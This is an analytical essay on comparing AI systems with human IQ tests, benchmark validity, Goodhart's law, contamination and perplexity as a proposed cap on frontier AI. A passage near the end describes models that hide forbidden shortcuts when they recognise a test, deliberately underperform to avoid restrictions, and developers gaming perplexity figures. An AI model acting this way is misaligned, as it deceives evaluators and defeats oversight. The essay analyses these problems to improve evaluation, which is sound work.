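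The program handled only a few of the nine common question types that Sanghi and Dowe identified. When it couldn't process a question with four options, they gave it a quarter of a point, the average score from guessing. They also retyped most questions in a form it could read. The program scored between 59 and 112.5 on 12 tests, with an average of 96.

That average depends heavily on the choice of tests. Eight of the 12 came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged 105.5 on those but 78 on the other four. It did well on tests with many number and pattern questions and badly on tests that required language and general knowledge. Several of the tests came from websites, whose norms may be much less reliable than those of a professional test. These problems don't weaken the main result, that a program with no general ability at all can get an average score on a published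 IQ test.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to have experts devise a new set of tests that would give Watson a real IQ. In the harder version of his challenge, the programmers would not know the question types in advance. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that experts could find tests that people pass and machines fail, but that such tests would resemble the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. They would detect whether the test-taker was human, and the experts would have to replace them whenever programs improved.

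This is a strong objection to choosing questions on the basis that current machines fail them. The ARC tests, whose designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, have needed replacing in much the same way. The objection is weaker against keeping the question types secret, which prevents programmers from writing a rule for each type beforehand.

### One test for people and a simple algorithm

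Dowe and Hernández-Orallo proposed a universal test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to in each situation.

The test-taker moves around a network of cells. Two other characters visit the cells in repeating patterns, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the test-taker has to work out which is which and where they will go next. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random play averages 0. Each test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells per exercise and 350 moves in total. People saw coloured squares and arrows, while the algorithm received the same information as data.

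The people averaged 0.237 and the algorithm 0.259. This small difference could easily be due to chance, since the reported statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the algorithm. Both did worse on more complex patterns, so the scores were not just noise.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They thought the test was not general enough, partly because it gave little credit for building on earlier knowledge. The researchers had also helped the algorithm by tuning its two settings. They tried each of 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 moves, a total of 4 billion moves. This tuning was much less useful to the algorithm than 4 billion moves of practice would be to a person, but the people had only their 350 moves. Unlike the algorithm, however, they could use what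 they learned in one exercise in the next.

### Search engines and six-year-olds

Other researchers went ahead and ranked machines by IQ. Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, tested 50 search engines and 150 people, 50 each at the ages of 6, 12 and 18. They used 15 subtests and asked 20 psychologists to set the weights. The questions included "Which river is the longest in the world?" and a request for a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter. A search engine got credit only if the correct answer was in its first result. These are the scores in percent for Google, which did best of the search engines, and for two of the age groups:

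| | Weight | Google | Age 6 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 6% | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Translation | 3% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Calculation | 6% | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Putting things in order | 5% | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Five subtests of innovation | 60% | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Taking in and expressing text, sound and pictures | 20% | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| "IQ" | | 26.5 | 55.5 | 97 |

The totals are percentages of the maximum score, whereas an IQ compares a person with others of the same age. The average six-year-old and the average 18-year-old therefore both have an IQ of 100. The 18-year-olds' total of 97 resembles a normal IQ only by coincidence.

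The gap between Google and the children also depends on the weights. Google scored zero on all five innovation subtests, which make up 60% of the total. If all 15 subtests counted equally, Google would get 45 and the six-year-olds 63. Two years later, *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reported scores of 47.28 for Google and 23.94 for Apple's Siri, next to the human figures from 2014. Google's 21-point increase may show that search engines improved at these tasks, but these are not IQ points.

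Researchers in Chicago gave the verbal part of a Wechsler scale, a professional IQ test for young children, to ConceptNet 4, a database of common-sense facts with software for answering questions. According to UIC Today's *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, the system had the average IQ of a young child. It did well on vocabulary and recognising similarities but far worse than average on "why" questions. Robert Sloan, one of the researchers, said that such uneven scores in a child might be a sign that something was wrong.

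People now give IQ tests to chatbots, including figure puzzles like those set by Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2%. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against treating a high score as evidence of intelligence in the human sense in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

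This comparison suits personality tests better than ability tests. A chatbot's solution to a figure puzzle is a real solution, however the chatbot reached it. It is harder to know what to conclude from that solution, because an IQ score normally supports several conclusions that depend on facts about people.

### No natural population of machines

An IQ gives a person's rank in a population, so a machine's IQ requires a population too. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that no such population exists for machines, because a program can behave in any way someone can write down. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, also points out that machines don't form a species and that nobody knows which ones to average over.

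A model's IQ depends on the population it is compared with. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly. If the models on a public leaderboard average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its IQ relative to them is 130. If this year's leading models average 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its IQ relative to them is 85. Anyone could also raise the model's leaderboard IQ by uploading hundreds of weak models.

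AI scores are usually compared with human IQ by ranking the machine among people, but the result depends on the age of those people. A raw score that is average for a four-year-old is below average for a seven-year-old, and a machine has no comparable age. The original IQ formula, mental age divided by actual age, times 100, would give a one-year-old program that performs like a ten-year-old child an IQ of 1,000.

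An evaluator can avoid this problem by naming the comparison group, as Google DeepMind's framework does with its sample of adults. "This model outscored 98% of a representative sample of adults on these 60 puzzles" is meaningful. It is also much narrower than "this model has an IQ of 130", even though an IQ of 130 is at about the same percentile.

### From one test to other tasks

A short IQ test can help predict how a person will do on many untested tasks because people's abilities are correlated. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve. People who score 130 on the first test, two standard deviations above the mean, will average 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on the second, which is a score of 118. About 93% of them will score above the mean on the second test.

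The calculation uses a correlation measured in people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explained why it may not apply to machines. A short program can complete a series, a task closely related to general ability in people, while reading distorted letters was hard for machines in 2012 but probably has little to do with that ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also doubted whether machines had a general factor at all.

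Later studies did find a strong general factor among language models, so a model's results on some tests help predict its results on others. But the tests that reveal this factor may not be the ones that reveal general ability in people. Raven's matrices are among the best-known tests of general ability in people, but Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation between ten models' scores on the picture version and their results on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that a chatbot's score on Mensa-type picture puzzles is a poor predictor of its other abilities. Correlations among similar models are a better basis for predicting those.

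### Practice and leaked questions

Intelligence tests are designed for people who haven't practised them. A language model's training data may include the questions, and memorised answers can raise its score. Suppose a test has 40 questions, on which people average 20 correct answers with a standard deviation of 6. A model that can solve half of the questions would also get 20, for an IQ of 100. If it has memorised ten of the answers, it gets those ten and half of the other 30, or 25 in total. Its IQ rises to 100 + 15 × 5 ÷ 6 = 112.5, although it is no better at solving new problems.

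Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation but not practice with the format. Sanghi and Dowe's program could pass tests it had never seen because IQ tests reuse the same few types of question. Almost none of the programs that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues surveyed could take more than one kind of test. A developer could make a program that looks general, but isn't, by combining several of these and passing each question to the specialist program for its type.

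They recommend software that generates new questions of many types, including new types made by combining old ones. This would stop AI systems from relying on memorised answers. But developers with access to the generator could produce unlimited practice material, which is why Chollet advised against tasks that software can generate endlessly. A generator is safer if the examiners keep it secret and vary the types of problem as well as the details.

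### Scores above the human range

A machine that does better than everyone in the norming sample has no rank beyond first, and even large samples contain few people with very high scores. On a bell curve, a sample of 2,200 should contain:

| IQ above | Expected number of people |
|---|---|
| 130 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 |
| 160 | 0.07 |

Test-makers would need about 32,000 people to expect one score above 160. The problem is worse than the table suggests, because test-makers compare people of the same age. If they divide the 2,200 people into 11 age groups of 200, each group should contain four or five people above 130 and probably nobody above 145.

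The number of questions also limits the score. If people average 30 right answers on a 50-question test, with a standard deviation of 6, a perfect score is 3.33 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 150. Two systems that answer every question correctly both get 150, however much their abilities differ.

Adding ten very hard questions that no person in the sample can answer leaves the human average at 30. A machine that answers all 60 would then get an IQ of 175, a level that one person in 3.5 million would reach if scores followed a bell curve. But nobody has checked that the curve keeps its shape that far out. The 25 extra points also come entirely from how many hard questions the examiner added, and adding twenty would have raised the machine's IQ by 50 points instead.

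IQ scores are based on ranks among people, so scores of 160 and 175 for two AI models don't measure how much better the second one is. Item response theory doesn't rely on these ranks, so it can compare such systems if some questions are hard enough to separate them.

### Equal totals with different failures

Even within the human range, a score has the same meaning for people and machines only if measurement invariance holds between them. Formally, test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of every possible result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues explain how to test it with a simple factor model:

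score on a question = α + λ × ability + noise

Here α is the expected score at an ability of zero, and λ is the loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on ability. Suppose α is 50 for people and 70 for language models, while λ is 10 for both. A person with an ability of 2 and a model with an ability of 0 will then both score 70 on average. The scores can still be used to compare two models or two people, because α is the same for both, but not to compare a model with a person. If λ were close to zero for models, the question would be almost useless for measuring their ability.

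Similar average scores don't establish measurement invariance between humans and models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test scored from 1 to 5, on which many of the statements are reversed, so that agreeing lowers the score. If half are reversed, a model that always answers 4 gets 4 on half of the statements and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have an ordinary human personality even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

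To look for such problems question by question, psychometricians compare people from two groups who have the same overall ability. If one group still does better on a particular question, the question shows differential item functioning. This invented test has ten questions about words and ten about folded shapes:

| | Words | Shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
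| Models | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 20 |

The models and the people have equal totals, but the models' odds of answering a word question correctly are six times the people's, and the reverse is true for shape questions. The tie depends on the mix of questions, since with twice as many word questions the models would score 20 points and the people 16.

The table also can't show which questions are fair to both groups. If the word questions are fair, the models are more able and the shape questions are unfair to them, but if the shape questions are fair, the people are more able and the word questions are unfair to people. Psychometricians normally solve this problem with anchor questions, which they have reason to believe work equally well in both groups. It is hard to know which questions would work as anchors for people and machines.

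Large shifts occur even when the test-takers are all language models. Dhar and colleagues studied translated questions and found that, on average, 48% of arithmetic problems and 32% of questions on other subjects functioned differently in another language than in English. For those questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

College algebra questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) reports that the questions' order of difficulty for people correlated at 0.87 with the order for GPT-3.5 and at 0.78 with the order for GPT-4. But models' estimates of difficulty can still be wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a test whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2, for which a language model's estimates had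 a typical error of 1.9. It also cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian school exam.

A model sometimes fails a question because of a fault in it that people would hardly notice. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares 267 first-year physics students with three models on 21 questions about relative motion. Each model answered every question 30 times. GPT-5.2 consistently failed one question because of a problem with the question's English translation, but someone who saw only the total scores might have attributed the lost marks to a poor understanding of physics.

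Differential item functioning can also reflect a real difference in ability. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 questions from American school tests and looked for words that predicted which questions would favour one group of pupils. Many of the words belonged to topics the tests were supposed to cover. Removing every question on which people and models differ would make the comparison look fairer but hide what each is bad at. The examiner has to find out why people and models differ on a question before deciding whether to remove it.

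### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison keeps the task the same and fits the interface to the test-taker. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that examiners already do this for people, for example by giving a deaf person a written test and a blind person an oral one. Pictures are harder to adapt. Sanghi and Dowe worried in 2003 that describing a picture to their program in symbols would solve too much of the problem for it. Khoja and Hiscott later found that leading models did much better on Raven's matrices when given a description in words, which suggests that the worry was justified. An evaluator could report results for both the pictures and the descriptions, since the difference shows how much of the failure is due to perception.

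For a fair comparison, people and machines need the same instructions and tools, and questions that are new to both. The evaluator should say who the people were and publish results for each question so that others can look for differential item functioning. Testing invariance properly requires a sample of models as well as people, which brings back the problem of choosing a population. A result for 100 small open models may not hold for the next leading model, so researchers would have to repeat the check as models change.

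Sühr and colleagues would go further and develop new tests specifically for AI, starting from a theory of which traits AI systems have. This is a reasonable way to explain why a model succeeds or fails. But it would take years, and a score on a machine-only test would not show how the system compares with the people whose work it might do. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can give useful information about what models can do.

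Human results also make a benchmark easier to interpret. A score of 60% could be impressive or poor, and one way to find out is to test people on the same questions. In ARC-AGI-3, for instance, the number of moves people needed makes the score more informative than a count of finished levels. Using a human baseline this way doesn't assume that machines have a g factor or solve problems as people do.

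Comparing AI scores with human IQ is most useful when each ability is compared separately. In 2014 Google's total score was 26.5, far below a six-year-old's, although it was already well ahead on the subtests for general knowledge, translation and calculation. It scored zero for innovation. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similarly uneven profile for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Such extreme differences would be very unusual in a person, and an IQ would be a poor summary of that person's abilities. A research team can use the profile to choose what to work on, at least until the system outperforms everyone in the human sample and the comparison no longer measures its progress.

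## Checking what a score predicts and whether it survives being a target

A research team that chooses its next project from a profile of scores assumes that better scores will bring better results outside the tests. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* tie validity to a proposed use, so to test this assumption the team has to start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. "A model that scores ten points higher on this index will complete more of our analysts' weekly tasks" is specific enough, while "This index measures general capability" is too vague because it is compatible with almost any result.

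### Predicting results outside the test

To test the claim about analysts, researchers need an outside criterion, meaning a result that matters in its own right and is measured separately from the test. Another benchmark is often a poor criterion. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that existing models partly shape the benchmarks people build, so two measures can share the same fault. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. The essay suggests that a common artefact may explain this, in which case neither measure confirms the other. The close relation between the two therefore supports the index less than it appears to.

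Researchers also have to hold back some tasks and some models when they build the score, because a formula tuned to old results may fit only the quirks of those results. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, which means using earlier data to forecast results that are already known and then checking the forecasts. Some of the methods forecast a benchmark score directly from a model's training compute or release date. Others first forecast a general measure, such as the first principal component of scores on many benchmarks, and then convert it into a score on the chosen benchmark.

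The release date belongs in any such comparison because it is free, and a score that predicts no better than a calendar is not worth much. Suppose an index correlates at 0.8 with success at office work across several years of models. The index correlates at 0.9 with release date, and office work correlates at 0.85 with it. The correlation that remains once the effect of date is removed from both is:

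(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) ÷ √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15

The date alone would have predicted the office work slightly better than the index did. Despite the 0.8, the index would give almost no help to a company choosing between two models from the same month.

### Rating what each task demands

Item response theory can predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken, but only after other models have taken it, since the difficulty estimates come from their answers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which uses the text of a task to estimate its demands before any system has attempted it.

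The method uses 18 rubrics, each describing the levels of one demand. The demands include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of natural science, and judging what one does and doesn't know. A language model reads each task and rates it on every rubric. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the rubrics to pick small subsets of benchmark questions, says that the ratings run from 0 to 5 and that GPT-4o assigns them. A question about the boiling point of water on a mountain might get 2 for natural science, 1 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for social understanding.

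The next step is to see how a system's success falls as a demand rises. Here is an invented system on tasks whose main demand is quantitative reasoning:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 97% | 90% | 65% | 35% | 10% |

The system's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time, which is 3.5 here. Repeating this for every rubric gives an ability profile. The levels come from the rubrics, so unlike an IQ, the profile doesn't depend on who else took the test.

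Finally, the researchers train an assessor, a separate program that estimates a particular system's chance of succeeding at a task from the task's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. If a new task needs level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in natural science, a system with abilities of 3.5 and 2.5 in those areas will probably fail, and its profile suggests it will fail because it lacks knowledge of natural science.

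Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power for tasks the assessor had not seen, including tasks from entirely new benchmarks. The results on new benchmarks matter most, because unseen tasks from a familiar benchmark share the format and subject of tasks the assessor has seen. An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. If a model solves 85% of the tasks in a collection, an assessor that always predicts success is right 85% of the time but is useless for deciding which tasks to give the model.

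The rater is the weakest part of this method. A language model may misjudge a task it cannot do itself, and replacing GPT-4o with a newer rater could shift the demand levels and every ability calculated from them. The rubrics also have to describe levels hard enough for current systems. If a system solves nearly everything at level 5, its ability can't be measured until somebody writes level 6. Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, which is true of the scales in principle but not of a fixed collection of tasks.

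Even with these weaknesses, ADeLe comes closer to what a user needs than an overall index does. Two models with equal averages may perform differently on the user's task, and ADeLe makes a separate prediction for each task that anyone can check.

### Index leaders at real work

Epoch AI has checked its index against the work of its own staff. The Epoch Automation Reports test models on tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and hold them to the standard Epoch AI expects of people. The models must gather context and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong compared six models, including the two with the highest index scores, and none met the standard for an employee.

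Models with very different abilities can have the same average score. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each with 20 requirements, and an employee must meet at least 18 of them. A model that meets 13 requirements on every task averages 65% but completes no task to standard. A model that does 13 tasks perfectly and fails the other seven completely also averages 65%, but it could take over those 13 tasks now. For someone deciding what to delegate, the number of tasks done to standard is more useful than the average.

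Hong's result is consistent with the index, which only compares models with one another and has no score that marks the level of a competent employee. But the result contradicts the view that a record score is evidence that a model can do a researcher's job. Six models are too few to settle whether the index ranks models correctly for this work, because a correlation across six has to exceed 0.81 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

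Epoch AI is also one small research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) offers a second outside criterion, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Lee had found a similar weakness in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, using software benchmarks. Together, the two results are better evidence of a weakness than either alone, although they tested different models.

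The choice of work matters here as much as the choice of tests did for the general factor. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the areas where the most advanced models will make the most difference. That is a sensible way to track the frontier, but a town council would learn little from it about which model to buy.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model specifically for the benchmark. This last problem gets worse as people care more about the score.

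### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to collapse once a government uses them to control the economy. A simple model shows how a test score can stop tracking ability in the same way once it becomes a target. Let each system's score be its ability plus its test preparation, meaning anything that raises the score without raising the ability. Suppose that the two are independent and that ability has a variance of 1. If the variance of preparation is v, then:

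correlation between score and ability = 1 ÷ √(1 + v)

Before anyone cares about the test, nobody prepares, and v is 0. As the score becomes important, some laboratories prepare a great deal and others hardly at all:

| Variance of preparation | Correlation with ability | Ability gained, on average, per 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

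Selecting the highest score makes the problem worse. If a team tries 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that score is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Without preparation, the team gains 2.5 units of ability. When v is 3, the standard deviation of the scores is 2, so the winning score is 5 units above average, but only a quarter of that is ability. The team has gained 1.25 units and believes it has gained 5. This can happen without cheating, because "preparation" here could be a lucky match between one version's tendencies and the test's answer format.

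A high correlation among current models doesn't rule out the problem either. If every laboratory adds the same 10 points through preparation, v stays at 0 and the correlation stays at 1. The ranking is perfect, but the trend over time includes 10 points of progress that never took place. This error doesn't matter when the score is used to choose between models, but it does when the score is used to track the speed of AI progress.

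### Leaked answers, practice and recognised tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Faulty answer keys can reveal it. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A model that answered every question correctly, without having been trained on the key, would match the key only on the sound questions. To score 97%, it would also have to match the key on more than half of the faulty ones (3.5 ÷ 6.5 = 54%). A few matches could be luck, because some faulty questions have two defensible answers, but half would be hard to explain that way. A lower score, such as the 90.2% GPT-4.1 achieved in 2025, doesn't show whether answers leaked, because a model can reach it either way.

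Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test without containing any of its questions. This is harder to judge, because some of it is ordinary teaching. A model that practises thousands of algebra problems before an algebra test may have learned algebra. One way to tell is to give the model fresh problems on the same subject in another format. If training raises its score on the target benchmark by 20 points and its score on the fresh problems by 18, it has mostly learned the subject. A gain of only 2 points on the fresh problems means that most of what it learned helps only on the benchmark.

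A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 20% of its ordinary work but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises three tests out of four, evaluators will see shortcuts in only 0.25 × 20% = 5% of tests, a quarter of the true rate. A more capable successor, equally prone to shortcuts but able to recognise 19 tests out of 20, would take them in only 1% of tests, and evaluators might record this as an improvement.

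When a high score triggers restrictions, a model may deliberately do badly, or its developer may train it to hide a skill. The score is then only a lower limit on the model's capability. Evaluators can try to draw out hidden skills by training the model further on the task and checking whether its score jumps sooner than real learning could explain.

A model may recognise a test's format without behaving differently. Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of the ARC colour code, for example, doesn't show that it tried harder or less hard. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often a model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does.

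### The price of fresh questions

Keeping questions secret is the usual defence against leaks, but outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. Researchers could count the errors in MMLU because it is public. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each test of a commercial model risks a leak and every published score gives developers a little information about what works.

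Writing fresh questions for each round avoids most leaks but breaks the comparison with earlier rounds. If the new questions are 0.4 units harder on the Rasch scale, a model that scored 60% last year will score 50% this year without having changed. Evaluators can link the two rounds by running last year's models on the new questions, as long as the companies still offer those models and the budget covers it.

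Many exam boards compromise by using a rotating set. Most questions are new, but a few secret ones, called anchors, stay the same so that examiners can link the rounds. A leaked anchor, however, damages the whole scale. Suppose a system has an ability of 0 and the anchors have a difficulty of 0, so it should get half of them right. Because some have leaked, it gets 73%, and the evaluators conclude that its ability is 1. It gets 50% on the new questions, which also have a true difficulty of 0, so the evaluators record their difficulty as 1. After the evaluators retire the anchors, the next system with an ability of 0 also gets 50% on those questions and receives a score of 1. Scores are now a full unit too high, and the error carries into later rounds.

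Security trades off against comparability, and the right balance depends on the use. A team comparing two versions of its own model this week can give both the same new test and then discard it. Anyone tracking progress over ten years needs anchors and has to pay to check them.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure is under the most pressure when its score decides what companies may build. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that these limits should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no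 limits. Whether Downes is right depends on what the thresholds are and how anyone would measure them. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity as the measure.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the average loss:

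perplexity = exp(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.9, the perplexity falls to 6.7. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, developers measure perplexity on text they kept out of training.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He also describes the process as compression, because the better one can predict a text, the fewer bits one needs to store it. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to 2.9 bits per token.

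Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures for log-perplexity, which is the average loss, to start the discussion. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Perplexity avoids several problems of ordinary benchmarks. People write new text every day, so evaluators never run out of fresh material. It needs no harness, answer format or human grader. It also hasn't saturated, although some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how close a loss of 0.68 is to the lowest possible.

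The figures are much less comparable than they look, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 500 on a passage, but one reads it as 250 tokens and the other as 200. Their average losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, but the result still depends on the choice of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily build one dataset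 to test every company's models.

It is also hard to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI could link 0.76 to mathematics only afterwards, and "further transformative capabilities" is too vague a forecast to be proved wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* similarly finds that researchers can predict pretraining performance well from a model's scale, but not the resulting scores on multiple-choice tests. One reason is that the scores also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3, its loss on that option is 1.2 whatever the other options get, but it answers correctly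 if the strongest wrong option has 0.2 and incorrectly if that option has 0.4.

### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

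The most important is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures, with capability on an index whose values are close to Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
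| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is 12 points behind o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notices the same pattern over a longer period in OpenAI's data, where the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 Pro is 29 points ahead of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

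Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining focused on a method that companies had already begun to supplement with reasoning at the time of use.

Kaplan's examples could be unusual, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52% of the progress (6.9 ÷ 13.3) would have continued with no improvement in perplexity. The plausible range is 35% to 75%.

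Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Under a cap, companies would probably move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could increase the 6.9 points. But the gains at a fixed perplexity might run out if later stages of training need an ever better base model. Some of the 6.9 points may also not reflect greater capability, because the release date in his equation captures everything that raised scores over time, including better preparation for benchmarks.

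Another drawback is that developers can change a model's perplexity. According to oaoage, Kaplan is thinking of changes to how they set up training or format the evaluation. Under a cap, a company that wants to build a stronger model has an unusual incentive to make its perplexity look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

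A developer could also game the measure more subtly. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 20.7, which raises the average to about 0.96, close to GPT-3.5's level, with little effect on what the model can do. Auditors could catch this by inspecting the training data or by briefly retraining the model to see whether its loss drops. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases that are truly ambiguous. For example, a company might switch to training models to predict several tokens at once, and nobody could say whether the resulting rise in perplexity counted as gaming.

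Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. A model that learns from rewards can learn to satisfy whatever assigns the reward instead of doing what people want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's reply, which makes the related point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. If methods keep improving at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, a company could finish a one-year cap and immediately train a model that would have needed six times as much computation a year earlier. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang, and would also limit research into better pretraining methods.

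### A research signal and a limit

Few signals are better than perplexity for research on pretraining. A team that compares two methods can hold the data, tokens and computation equal, which removes most of the objections about comparability. Holding the data equal also answers Chollet's concern about experience, because otherwise a lower loss might only mean that one model had been trained on more text. Perplexity is also precise. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million tokens has a typical error of about 0.002, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related. That is small enough to detect a modest improvement from one week to the next, which Epoch AI's index can't do. But perplexity would give no guidance to a team working on reinforcement learning, and a laboratory that relied on it alone would have seen little improvement between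 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

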